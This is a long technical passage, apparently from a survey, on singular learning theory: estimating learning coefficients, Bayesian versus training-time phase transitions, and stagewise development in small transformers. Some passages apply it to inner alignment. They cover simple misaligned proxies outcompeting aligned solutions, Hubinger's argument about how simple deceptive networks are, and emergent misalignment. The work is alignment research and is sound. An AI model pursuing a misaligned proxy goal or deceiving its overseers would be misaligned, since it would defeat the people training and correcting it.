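At 1,000 examples, the odds in favour of the simple solution peak at more than 10²⁵ to 1, although it fits the data worse. They are still about 100 to 1 in its favour at 8,600 examples, but about 100 to 1 against it at 9,630. This rapid switch is a Bayesian phase transition, and the theory predicts when it happens from the differences in loss and learning coefficient between the two solutions.

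The prediction depends on the remaining terms cancelling. These include the constants in the two volumes, any difference in prior weight between the regions and any difference in multiplicity. If they added up to 10 in favour of the accurate solution, the switch would come at about n = 8,000 instead of 9,100. A discrepancy of this size matters little when Δλ is 10 or more, but it could easily determine the outcome when Δλ is small.

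Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the inequality to alignment by supposing that u is simple but misaligned and v is complex but aligned. Even if the intended behaviour is the unique optimum on the training data, a Bayesian learner with limited data may settle on a simplified version of it. They argue that the aligned solution is the more complex one, which the mathematics doesn't show, on the grounds that human values involve many special cases and that a heuristic can satisfy most training examples without them.

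The loss gap is small when a proxy fails on only a few training examples. In the coin game, "go right" should add little loss if only 2% of the levels have randomly placed coins. With Δλ still at 10 but a gap of 0.0001, the switch would come only after about 1.4 million examples. With no gap, the posterior favours the solution with the smaller LLC, as *Patterning* (2026) states. These numbers are only illustrative for an agent that learns from reward, where a version of the trade-off uses regret instead of loss. They also describe a Bayesian learner, and gradient descent may not make the same trade-off.

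### Curvature, parameter count and description length

Researchers had long suspected that networks generalise better in flat parts of the loss surface, and they usually measured flatness by second derivatives. λ measures something different. The losses w² and 100w² differ a hundredfold in curvature, but both have λ = 1/2, because curvature changes only the constant c. The losses w⁴ and w⁶ both have zero second derivative at the minimum, but have λ = 1/4 and λ = 1/6 respectively. Standard formulas for the volume of a basin use the determinant of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, so they do not apply at degenerate solutions, where this determinant is zero.

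Second derivatives also change when the weights of a ReLU network are rescaled, even if the network computes the same function. Lau and colleagues proved that any smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves the LLC unchanged. They tested this on small ReLU networks by rescaling two neighbouring layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimated LLC stayed the same within statistical error. They had to adjust the sampler by hand for each rescaling, so the test does not show that an estimate without this adjustment would be equally stable.

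A trained network's learning coefficient, λ, can be far smaller than its parameter count would suggest. Lau and colleagues trained a network with 1,863,690 parameters to recognise handwritten digits and estimated its λ at around 1,000. If the network were a regular model, λ would be half the parameter count, or about 932,000.

Description length is closest to λ in spirit, and it is the notion Hubinger used when he compared the code lengths of aligned and deceptive networks. Yet the two can disagree completely. Lau and colleagues constructed a model with a single parameter w between 0 and 1:

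f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

Here f₁ is the identity function, which takes almost no code, and f₂ is a random lookup table, which takes a lot. The model computes f₁ at w = 1, where the loss grows like (1 − w)² and λ = 1/2. It computes f₂ at w = 0, where the loss grows like w¹⁶ and λ = 1/16. The smaller λ biases the model towards the lookup table.

λ measures how complex a function is for a particular model to implement. Lau and colleagues made this point partly in reply to Joar Skalse, a critic of the theory. They agreed with him that a bias towards low λ does not by itself explain why networks prefer functions that are simple in the ordinary sense. They also thought their own example contrived, since the weights of a real network behave more like source code than like a dial between two prepared functions. They suggested that λ might turn out to be less dependent on the model for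 neural networks, but they did not prove it.

Two later results connect λ with code length. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), Urdshals and colleagues studied a two-part code, which transmits a distribution first and then the data encoded with it. They proved that the length of a suitable two-part code exceeds the length achievable with the true distribution by only λ log n, up to smaller terms. Troiani and Murfet studied Solomonoff's distribution, which weights every program that could produce the data by 2 to the power of minus its length. They proved that the code length it assigns to the data is at most n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n, up to smaller terms and a constant that accounts for describing the model.

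Under that bound, a small λ guarantees a short description of the data, but a large λ does not rule one out, because a quite different program may be shorter. Neither result gives the code length that Hubinger's argument depends on. Replacing that length with λ therefore changes the argument, and a deceptive network with the shortest code might not have the smallest λ.

### Estimating the coefficient of a trained network

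Researchers cannot directly measure a volume in a space with millions of dimensions, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ from how much the loss rises when they disturb a network's parameters.

**1. Define a distribution around the solution.** The estimator uses a tempered posterior, in which a factor β weakens the influence of the data. A penalty holds the parameters near the trained solution w*:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖²)

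The penalty pulls the weights back toward a chosen point, and γ sets how strongly. The standard choice of β is 1/log n, because Watanabe proved that the average loss under this posterior then matches the free energy in its leading terms.

**2. Draw samples with noisy gradient steps.** The sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), starts at w* and repeats the update

w ← w − (η/2) · [nβ ∇L_B(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise

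where L_B is the loss on a random batch of examples, η is the step size and the noise is Gaussian with variance η. The gradient pulls the parameters towards lower loss, the spring pulls them back to w*, and the noise pushes them around. A sample costs about as much as one step of ordinary training. Researchers discard the early samples, from before the loss has levelled off.

**3. Convert the excess loss into λ.** The estimate is

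λ̂ = nβ · (average loss over the samples − loss at w*)

With a million examples, nβ is about 72,400, so an average rise of 0.01 in the loss gives an estimate of about 724.

The volume law explains the multiplication by nβ. If the volume with excess loss below ε grows like ε^λ, then the excess loss has a density proportional to ε^(λ−1) · exp(−nβε) under the tempered posterior. The mean of this density is λ/(nβ), so multiplying by nβ recovers λ. For a quadratic loss, λ is 1/2 per parameter, whatever the curvature.

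### How far to trust the estimates

The accuracy that Timaeus reported for deep linear networks was measured against the mathematician Miki Aoyagi's exact formula for the learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues randomly generated more than 500 such networks, estimated the learning coefficient of each, and compared the results with the formula. The estimates stayed close to the exact values even when gradient descent had to find the solution first. The researchers tuned the sampler separately for each range of network sizes, and some runs failed because the sampler became unstable.

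The test was weaker than it looked because Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest coefficient among all optimal settings, while Lau and colleagues measured randomly chosen ones, whose LLC might be larger. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, avoided this problem with a benchmark that gives the exact LLC of each setting. It includes extremely degenerate solutions in networks with up to 100 million parameters, and less degenerate ones in networks with about 10,000.

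On this benchmark, SGLD was accurate at the less degenerate solutions but underestimated λ at the most degenerate ones, where its average estimate was close to the true value only at step sizes that made a significant fraction of runs diverge. RMSPropSGLD, a variant that adapts the step size to each parameter, worked over a wider range of step sizes and was better at ranking solutions by their true LLC, although it overestimated λ at less degenerate solutions. Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried both samplers on parts of a small language model. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD failed visibly, while SGLD could return plausible but wrong values, an error researchers may not notice when they don't know the true LLC.

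There is no comparable test for nonlinear networks of realistic size. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds for one small class. It also reports that an earlier formula, valid where the set of optimal settings is smooth, can be far from the known values, which suggests that points where this set crosses itself need separate treatment. On a small ReLU network, Lau and colleagues found that SGLD agreed with a slower sampler that uses all the data at every step. This suggests that random batches add little error, but both samplers could share other errors.

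Comparisons between networks are easier to defend. Lau and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet18 with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum, keeping the sampler's settings fixed within each comparison. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates of the learning coefficient and better accuracy on test images. Training loss reached zero in most cases, so it could not have distinguished these networks. The results fit Murfet's view that changes in the estimate are more trustworthy than its absolute value.

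No theorem guarantees that the sampler works. Existing proofs assume that the gradient grows at most in proportion to the distance travelled, or impose similar limits. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks with more than one layer violate these assumptions, and earlier results suggest that simple samplers may diverge when that happens. They call the estimator's success near a solution an open theoretical problem. Lau and colleagues also had to conjecture that the spring leaves the coefficient unchanged for suitable values of γ.

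The estimate depends on several sampler settings. If the step size is too small or the chain too short, the sampler explores too little and the estimate is too low. If the step size is too large, the estimate can become far too high or the run can crash. Researchers also often depart from β = 1/log n because SGLD behaves better at other temperatures, as *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Carroll and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01, with eight chains of 4,000 steps each. They discarded the first 2,500 steps after inspecting how the loss changed along the chains.

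With nβ = 30, an estimate of 30 means that the loss rose by 1 on average. The estimate can differ from λ, which is defined in the limit as the rise in loss goes to zero. For example, the loss w⁴ + 0.01w² has λ exactly 1/2, but at tolerances well above 0.0001 the w⁴ term dominates and the volume grows as if λ were 1/4. The estimate is best understood as a measure of complexity at the scale the sampler explores.

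The spring can also distort the estimate. A direction with second derivative h contributes ½ · nβh/(nβh + γ) instead of ½. With the settings of Carroll and colleagues, a direction with h = 0.001 would contribute 0.375, and much flatter directions would contribute almost nothing.

This problem has already affected work on alignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies language models that start to misbehave broadly after training on narrow harmful data, and estimates λ along particular directions in weight space, including one associated with a misaligned persona. The curvature along these directions was so small that the spring dominated it, and the absolute estimate could not distinguish a regular minimum from a singular one for any direction.

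The LLC is defined only at a local minimum. A saddle point, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, has no LLC because the volume of nearby settings with loss below L(w*) + ε doesn't shrink to zero with ε. Levine lists finding the right substitute as an open problem, and suggests counting only the settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's. The estimator still returns a number at such points. The number can be negative if the sampler drifts to settings with lower loss than w*, although a volume exponent can't be negative. A stronger spring or a shorter chain may remove the negative value, but the sampler may then explore too little. A network in the middle of training is usually not at a minimum, so an LLC curve over training shows how the loss responds to disturbance at each checkpoint. The theory connects that response to the posterior only near a minimum.

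## Whether gradient descent selects solutions as Bayesian learning does

The free energy formula describes a learner that weighs every parameter setting at once, while gradient descent follows a single path through them. The 2023 proposal linked the two by conjecturing that most of the sudden changes researchers see in training are transitions of the posterior. If this is right, the losses and learning coefficients of two solutions indicate which one training will reach first and whether it will later switch to the other. Otherwise, developers could know that "go right" is simpler than "reach the coin" and still not be able to predict which one training will produce.

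### Two kinds of transition

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) made the conjecture testable in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. They began by distinguishing dynamical from Bayesian phase transitions, which are often both just called "phase transitions".

In a Bayesian phase transition, one region of parameter space, β, overtakes another, α, in posterior probability at some critical number of examples n. The posterior is computed afresh for each n, so nothing travels through parameter space. Chen and colleagues count any such swap as a local transition, even if other regions are more probable, and call it global only if α dominates the whole posterior beforehand and β dominates it afterwards.

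A critical point is a point where the gradient of the loss is zero. In a dynamical transition, a training run passes close to one critical point and later close to another, with no others in between. The loss curve typically plateaus, drops sharply and plateaus again.

Bayesian and dynamical transitions need not occur together. Training may never make a transition that the Bayesian posterior makes if the two regions lie far apart or high loss separates them. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed a link in one direction only. Their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis holds that whenever training makes a dynamical transition from α to β, a Bayesian transition from α to β exists at some sample size n.

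This is a weaker claim than it may sound. Write ΔL, Δλ and Δc for the changes in loss, LLC and constant terms between α and β. The two free energies are equal when

n ΔL + Δλ log n + Δc = 0

If ΔL is negative and the constants are equal, this has a solution only when Δλ is positive, which is the test Murfet described. The hypothesis is therefore largely the claim that the LLC rises whenever the loss drops to a lower plateau. It does not predict when training makes the transition or explain why.

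### Pentagons and hexagons

The toy model of superposition is small enough to check both sides. The version that Chen and colleagues studied takes six inputs, compresses them into two numbers and tries to reconstruct all six:

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a 2×6 matrix and b holds six biases, for a total of 18 parameters. In each training example, one input has a random value between 0 and 1 and the others are zero. Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that represents one input, and in many solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A hexagon represents all six inputs, and a pentagon represents only five. The researchers proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of the loss.

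Here the learning coefficient λ is half the number of independent directions in which moving the parameters changes the loss. Rotating the hexagon doesn't change the loss, but moving in any of the other 17 directions does, so λ is 17/2 = 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow's two coordinates and its bias can also vary freely, which leaves 14 directions and λ = 7. A variant of the pentagon always outputs 1/12, the average value, for the input it doesn't represent. This lowers the loss slightly but fixes the three free parameters, so λ is 8.5 again.

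| Configuration | λ | Loss | Prior term | Free energy at n = 400 | Free energy at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 | 3.62 | 73.1 | 120.7 |
| Pentagon with constant guess | 8.5 | 0.06180 | 3.63 | 79.3 | 124.1 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 6.38 | 76.6 | 113.3 |

The last two columns add n times the loss, λ log n and the prior term. The prior is a normal distribution centred on zero, so its term is half the squared length of the parameter vector. This term is larger for the hexagon, whose arrows are longer, and it is the only constant term that Chen and colleagues included. With these values, the hexagon should replace the pentagon at n = 601. Without the prior term, the switch should come at about n = 445.

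To test the prediction, the researchers generated ten data sets for each number of examples n, drew 3,000 samples from the posterior for each data set, and sorted the samples by their number of corners and positive biases. The hexagon became more common than the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples. The sorting was unreliable below 400 examples, so agreement there means little. The match near 600 is good evidence for the formula, which mathematicians had proved only in the limit of infinite n.

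The researchers tested gradient descent separately. They trained on 1,000 examples and started each run near a square, so that it would pass through solutions with high loss. About a quarter of 30 such runs made a transition. They also started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100. In both sets of runs, the loss plateaued at the values of known critical points, and the researchers identified eight different transitions between those points.

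In all eight, the estimated LLC rose as the loss fell. For six, the free energy curves suggested a Bayesian antecedent. The other two involved very degenerate squares, where the corresponding n is so low that small errors in λ or the constants could make the Bayesian transition disappear. The estimator returned negative values for the most degenerate squares, so only the ranking of its estimates was usable for them.

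The theory also requires each successive transition to reduce the loss by less per unit of added λ than the one before. The observed sequences fit this pattern. For example, the critical n is about 380 for the step from a square to the pentagon and about 1,600 for the next step, to the pentagon with a constant guess.

Yet training never went from the pentagon to the hexagon, the one transition that the researchers had confirmed in the posterior. At n = 1,000, the size of the training set, the free energies in the table make the hexagon about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon. Training instead moved from the pentagon to its constant-guess variant, although by the formula the plain pentagon is about 30 times as probable as the variant at that n. That step does have a Bayesian antecedent, since the variant becomes more probable than the plain pentagon near n = 1,600. But by then the hexagon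 is more than a hundred million times as probable as either pentagon, so both hold almost none of the posterior.

The same critical points organise both the posterior and training in this model, and training moves between them in the expected direction. The posterior for the actual data set did not predict where runs would stop. Because the researchers chose unusual starting points, the runs also don't show how often training from an ordinary random start would find the hexagon.

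### A general rule that gives way to memorised tasks

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, by Carroll and colleagues, tests the same idea in two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters. Each training sequence contains 16 pairs (x, y). Each x is a random vector with eight entries, and y is the dot product of x and a hidden vector t, the "task", plus noise. The transformer must predict each y from its x and the pairs before it. The researchers drew t for each sequence from a fixed list of M tasks and varied M from 1 to 32,768.

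Two strategies work well. A transformer can memorise the list, weight each listed task by how well it fits the pairs so far, and predict with the weighted average. This is the best possible strategy for any finite list. A transformer can also ignore the list and estimate t from the pairs by ridge regression, a form of least squares that keeps the estimate small. Ridge regression works for tasks that are not on the list, and when the list is long, its predictions on listed tasks are nearly as good as the weighted average.

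| Tasks in training (M) | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | Straight to the memorising strategy |
| 6 and 8 | Memorising, after a partial improvement on new tasks |
| 16 to 128 | Towards ridge regression, then to memorising |
| 182 and 256 | Ends between the two strategies |
| 362 and more | To ridge regression, and stays there |

In the middle range, the loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again. The researchers also compared all the transformers' predictions on the same 512 sequences, at checkpoints throughout training, and looked for the main directions in which the predictions varied. One of the top two directions matched the difference between memorising and ridge regression, although the analysis used no information about either strategy. Together the two directions accounted for 27.5% of the variation.

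Carroll and colleagues explain the pattern by the trade-off between loss and complexity. As the list of tasks grows, memorising it should require a more complex solution and improve less on the accuracy of ridge regression. With few tasks, memorising is both simpler and more accurate, so the trade-off never favours ridge regression. With an intermediate number, memorising is more accurate but more complex, so training reaches ridge regression first. With many tasks, the gain in accuracy is so small that the switch to memorising should come very late.

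Their measurements of finished transformers broadly agree. The estimated LLC of the memorising networks rose with M and overtook that of the ridge networks at about the list length where the detour through ridge regression began. This is the study's most specific success, because the size of the coefficient helps to explain a change in behaviour. However, the estimates levelled off above M = 32, which the researchers had not expected. They suspect that the transformers did not fully memorise longer lists.

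A weakness of the comparison is that the researchers could not compute an LLC for ridge regression in the abstract. They instead used the LLC of transformers trained on very long lists as a stand-in for that of the ridge-like solution that other transformers had passed through on shorter lists. They acknowledge that the solutions that govern the path of training may not be the ones where training ends.

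The behaviour above the threshold is harder to reconcile with the theory. Memorising any finite list of tasks gives a lower loss than ridge regression, so a Bayesian learner must switch to memorising once it has enough data. Transformers trained on 362 or more tasks never made this switch. They might have lacked capacity or training time, or lost some of their ability to change, but gradient descent may also select solutions differently from Bayesian learning. A preliminary analysis reached no firm conclusion.

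The theory also describes change as the number of examples grows, whereas the experiment measures change over training steps, and no theorem converts one into the other. Carroll and colleagues therefore claim only a qualitative resemblance. They propose that training follows an undiscovered principle of "dynamic internal model selection" that depends mainly on loss and the LLC. That principle would also have to explain grokking, in which a network switches to a simpler solution with equal loss. The formula's leading terms don't predict such a switch as the amount of data grows, though its smaller terms can allow one.

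The two strategies, like the coin agent's two possible goals, can be hard to tell apart on the training distribution but produce different behavior outside it. A developer who tested one of the middle transformers at the right moment would have found the general rule, but further training would then have removed it.

### Skalse's objection and Murfet's reply

Joar Skalse, who had attended the 2023 summit in Berkeley, was not worried about the gap between gradient descent and Bayesian learning. He thought experiments had shown the two to be quite similar. His criticism, published later that year, was that the theory fails to explain generalisation even if networks are Bayesian learners. The argument runs as follows:

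1. Most of the functions that fit a large network's training data generalise badly, yet training tends to find one that generalises well, even when data are limited. Networks must therefore have an inductive bias towards simple functions.
2. Singular learning theory shows that the posterior comes to favour regions with a small λ.
3. A small λ does not by itself imply a simple function. The connection depends on the parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each setting of the parameters.
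4. The theorems hold for every map that meets their technical conditions, including maps that favour complicated functions. They cannot explain why neural networks favour simple ones.

Skalse illustrated the third step with a model that has 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The solution with the smallest λ need not be the simplest function. Lau and colleagues showed this with a one-parameter model in which a random lookup table has a smaller λ than the identity function. Skalse argued for the same point with an example that does not quite work, in which a polynomial with five coefficients is fitted to the single data point (1, 1). The constant function f(x) = 1 seems the simplest fit, but Skalse argued that x⁴ has the smallest λ, because most of the other parameters can then vary without changing the function. In fact, all the solutions have λ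 = 1/2. The loss on this data point depends only on the sum of the coefficients, which θ₁ alone can adjust, so the loss is a simple square in one direction and flat in the other 14.

A further objection is that the theory's theorems describe the limit of infinite data, where classical learning theory already guarantees good generalisation for any sufficiently well-behaved learner, so they don't explain generalisation from finite data. Another is that the theorems assume an analytic loss, which ReLU networks lack. With the loss min(|x|, |y|), for example, the point where the two zero-loss lines cross would not dominate the posterior the way a crossing of smooth valleys can.

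A professor at the University of Amsterdam replied that the theory does take the parameter-function map into account, since λ is calculated from it. This is true, but it doesn't answer the fourth step, because it doesn't show which functions have a small λ in a neural network.

Murfet largely agreed with Skalse on this point. He thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, provided that its assumptions hold well enough in practice. But he said existing results were far from explaining why neural networks, among all such models, generalise well on the data people actually use. That would require some ingredient specific to neural networks and an account of what makes data "natural". In his view, the theory still made real progress by reducing the question to why networks have low learning coefficients on such data.

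Murfet also conceded that the theory's advocates had given the wrong impression. He had met people, at the Berkeley meeting and elsewhere, who believed the theory had already explained why neural networks generalise. He called the criticism of the messaging fair and said that "to the extent it misleads people it is doing a disservice" to the research. For now, he saw the theory's value in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure, where Skalse also thought it could help. Murfet was more cautious than Skalse about the third premise of 2023, and thought he probably saw a larger gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent.

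They still disagreed about whether λ adds anything to the explanation. Skalse believed that a small λ probably correlates with simplicity in neural networks. But he argued that once we assume this, the map's bias towards simple functions can explain generalisation directly, without the theory. The best answer to this is practical, since researchers can estimate λ for a trained network but not the length of its shortest program.

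The question Murfet left open is the important one for inner alignment, because a bias towards small λ helps predict a network's goal only if we know which goals have a small λ in that architecture. Skalse thought that differences between architectures could strongly affect how likely a system is to become goal-directed at all.

### Errors at realistic data sizes

Dmitry Vaintrob raises a problem that would remain even if training were perfectly Bayesian. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he grants that the free energy formula is exact for a fixed network as the number of training examples, n, goes to infinity. But for a network with very many parameters, the formula's error may be enormous at any realistic n. In the worst case, the number of examples needed to guarantee the prediction grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters.

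The formula also needs the degeneracy to be exact, since adding even a tiny w² term to the loss w⁴ changes λ. Real networks have many such imperfections, for example where they approximate a polynomial with a function of a slightly different shape. Vaintrob expects that, in the limit of infinite data, these imperfections would remove nearly all the degeneracy except what the architecture guarantees. The low values of λ that researchers measure would then reflect the loss at the scale they sample, and the singularities in Watanabe's theorem would not explain them.

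In one of his two examples, networks learn modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. According to mean-field theory, a method from physics, each neuron's weights are a random sample from a common distribution, and the free energy depends mainly on that distribution. Experiments confirm this. No single solution's neighbourhood dominates, and the leading coefficient is irrational, although singular learning theory requires it to be rational.

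In the other example, a two-layer linear network has to reproduce a matrix. The theory gives a useful answer if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In trained networks, most singular values shrink gradually, with the i-th largest roughly proportional to i^(−α) for α between 0.3 and 0.5, so there is no gap between the large values and the negligible ones. Vaintrob reports that setting the values below some cutoff to zero and applying the theory gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy, though he omits much of the supporting mathematics.

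An earlier experiment he ran with Nina Panickssery is more favourable. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* reports estimates for networks of about 500 to 8,000 neurons that are within a factor of two of the theoretical value for an idealised network. This is encouraging but too imprecise to predict when a transition will happen, because doubling Δλ roughly doubles the n at which a Bayesian learner would switch.

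Vaintrob does not claim that the worst case is typical, and he admires much of the experimental work. He would describe its results in terms from physics, such as free energy and heat capacity, and would not attribute them to singularities. Most of the programme's measurements would be unaffected, but its prediction of when a more accurate solution displaces a simpler one would no longer be backed by a theorem. The pentagon and hexagon were close to an ideal test, with 18 parameters, several hundred examples and exact degeneracies. For Carroll's transformers, which had millions of parameters, the agreement was only qualitative.

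### The missing pieces and the opposing staircases

The two gaps Kosoy identified in the theory correspond closely to these difficulties. For the gap between Bayesian inference and practical training, she suggested that the theory might extend to a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which approaches the posterior through a long series of random steps. Some geometric quantity might determine how long the algorithm takes, much as λ determines how many examples a Bayesian learner needs. This time matters because a solution can have nearly all the posterior probability and still be hard to reach, as in the runs that never reached the hexagon.

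Kosoy also found no explanation of what sets neural networks apart from other singular models, which Murfet said the theory could not yet provide. Kosoy mentioned two possible answers. A universality result might show why transformers, or something like them, are about as good as an architecture can be. Alternatively, the learning coefficients of particular architectures might track another measure of simplicity that has an independent justification.

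Deep linear networks are a natural place to start on the first gap, because mathematicians can solve both the training process and the Bayesian side. Training such a network amounts to learning the singular values of a target matrix, one for each pattern, or mode, in the data. For two layers and suitably aligned starting weights, the strength a of a mode with singular value s follows

τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a)

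where τ sets the time scale. A small a grows slowly at first and then rises rapidly to s. Modes with larger s rise earlier, so if the starting weights are small and the modes rise at well-separated times, the loss falls like a staircase. Each plateau lies near a saddle point at which the network has learned the strongest modes and not yet the others. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, an early introduction to the learning coefficient, reported that the coefficient jumps up whenever the loss drops in these networks.

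The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the equation produces the staircase without involving a posterior. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (2025) extends this alternative explanation from linear networks to ReLU, convolutional and quadratic networks and a simplified form of attention. In its main example, the network pauses at a saddle where one unit could compute its function, then moves to a solution that needs two. Rising complexity alone therefore cannot show that training follows the posterior.

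The noise in stochastic gradient descent does not seem to turn it into a Bayesian sampler here either. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that noise does not fundamentally change the movement from saddle to saddle. The noise does carry information about progress, because the fluctuations along a mode are largest before the network has fully learned it. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal, also worked on this study.

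In September 2026, Levine posed the link between gradient descent and Bayesian learning as an open problem called "Opposing staircases". The LLC is not defined at a saddle, so a solution must first supply a local measure of complexity that is. It must then compute this measure for deep linear networks and prove or refute that it increases as the loss decreases. The measure must also be the one that controls generalisation in Bayesian learning. As a first check, Levine suggests running the existing estimator along a simulated staircase.

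His candidate is the volume exponent of the parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's. It will not produce a rising staircase, as can be seen in a network with two parameters, a and b. If the network's output is abx and the correct output is sx, the loss is ½(s − ab)². Near the saddle at a = b = 0, the loss differs from its value at the saddle by about s|ab|. The region where this difference is less than ε has an area proportional to ε log(1/ε), so the exponent is 1. At the minimum, where ab = s, the exponent is 1/2, so the candidate falls as the network learns.

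Close to any saddle, some settings have higher loss than the saddle and others have lower loss. Because the loss has a limited slope, any path from one group to the other must cross a band where the loss is within ε of its value at the saddle, and the part of the path inside that band has length at least proportional to ε. The band's volume therefore cannot shrink faster than ε, so the exponent in its scaling with ε is at most 1 at every saddle, however many modes the network has learned. A measure that rises with each new mode will need a different definition.

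No solution to Levine's problem appears to have been published by early December 2026. Mathematicians have made more progress on how the loss falls. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (October 2026) includes a theorem on the limit of very small starting weights. If the next mode starts at a size of order ρ, the network stays near each saddle for a time of order log(1/ρ), then moves to the next in a time that does not depend on ρ. The singular values of the data determine which modes the network has learned at each stage.

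## Developmental stages measured in language models

No comparable theorem exists for language models, so the first two premises from 2023 depend on experiments. Those premises are that enough structure forms in transitions and that quantities such as the LLC can detect those transitions. The most detailed experiments follow a small transformer as it learns to predict text, because researchers already knew of one structure that forms inside such networks.

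### N-grams and induction heads

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The simplest useful strategy is to predict the next token from the current one alone, which requires only the frequencies of bigrams, or pairs of consecutive tokens. A model that has also learned common n-grams, sequences of n consecutive tokens, can complete longer words and stock phrases. Skip n-grams contain gaps, as in "prevent ... from".

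These statistics describe language in general, whereas an induction head uses repetition in the current text. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the induction head predicts B the next time A appears, whatever the two tokens are. For example, a tokenizer might split the name "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". The model is unlikely to predict "urs" after "D" the first time the name appears, but it can copy the continuation from then on.

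An attention head is a part of a transformer that, at each position in the text, gives weights to the positions so far and brings in information from those with high weight. Predicting a repeated pair takes two heads in different layers:

1. At the first B, a previous-token head in the first layer attends to the position just before it. It adds to B's position the information that A came before.
2. At the second A, an induction head in the second layer looks for a position that carries this information. It finds the first B and raises the probability that B comes next.

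Together the two heads form the induction circuit, which gives the model a form of in-context learning, the ability to predict better by using earlier parts of the same text. Induction heads are a standard test case in the field, and Barez and colleagues discuss them in three chapters of their survey.

### Five stages in a small language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and about 3.4 million parameters. They left out the feedforward blocks that usually follow each attention layer, because Catherine Olsson and colleagues had found induction heads in this architecture in 2022. They trained the model for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens.

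The researchers estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout training and used the resulting curve alone to divide training into stages. They smoothed the curve, computed its slope against the logarithm of training time, and placed a boundary wherever the slope was at or near zero. The idea comes from Bayesian learning, in which the posterior stays concentrated near one solution between transitions. A plateau in the LLC might mark a similar pause in training.

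This gave five stages. The researchers then looked for changes in the model's predictions and internal structure that coincided with them.

| Stage | Steps | Predictions | Internal structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Approach the best possible bigram predictions | Information about token positions not yet useful |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Improve sharply on common 3-grams and 4-grams | Information about positions becomes useful |
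| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | No distinct change reported | Two first-layer heads begin to attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | In-context learning appears | Two second-layer heads become induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found | No significant change found |

Each entry comes from a separate measurement. For bigrams, the researchers compared the model's predictions with the frequencies of token pairs in the training data. The match was closest around the end of LM1, when the model was within 0.3 nats of the best possible score (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For n-grams, they divided the loss on ordinary text by the loss on the last tokens of 1,000 common n-grams, so that general progress would not count as knowledge of those n-grams. They tested whether the model used token positions by setting the weights that encode them to zero, which made almost no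 difference before the end of LM1 but raised the loss afterwards.

The heads of the induction circuit were identified using random token sequences, where knowledge of language could not help predict the next token. The measure of in-context learning was the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. This difference fell during LM4, as the second-layer heads began to attend to earlier occurrences of the current token.

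These results support the premise that the LLC can detect new structure. The researchers drew the boundaries on the LLC curve without using any knowledge of the circuit, and these boundaries roughly matched changes that other measurements confirmed. Four more models trained from different random starts also went through stages LM1 to LM4, although three of the five runs had extra boundaries late in training.

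But the researchers chose a network in which they expected a particular circuit, then searched for changes to match the stages, so this was not a blind test. They did not report how often an arbitrary division of training would also have matched some change. They found no change to explain the last stage, and a one-layer model they trained for comparison raises a similar problem. It finished learning bigrams at step 900, as the two-layer model did, but its LLC curve already had a boundary near step 400. The LLC then fell until step 900, and the researchers did not closely investigate why.

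The premise that structure forms in transitions is less well supported if transitions have to be sudden. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to read from and write to the same internal channels during LM2, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs changed measurably. The circuit was complete only at the end of LM4, which alone took 17% of training. Its formation is easy to recognise in the measurements, but it took a long time and crossed two stage boundaries.

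### Stages in which complexity falls

Hoogland and colleagues also studied a transformer with about 52,000 parameters that learns linear regression from examples in its input. Unlike Carroll's transformers, which trained on tasks from a fixed list, this one received a new task in every sequence. Its LLC curve also divided training into five stages, which recurred in all five runs.

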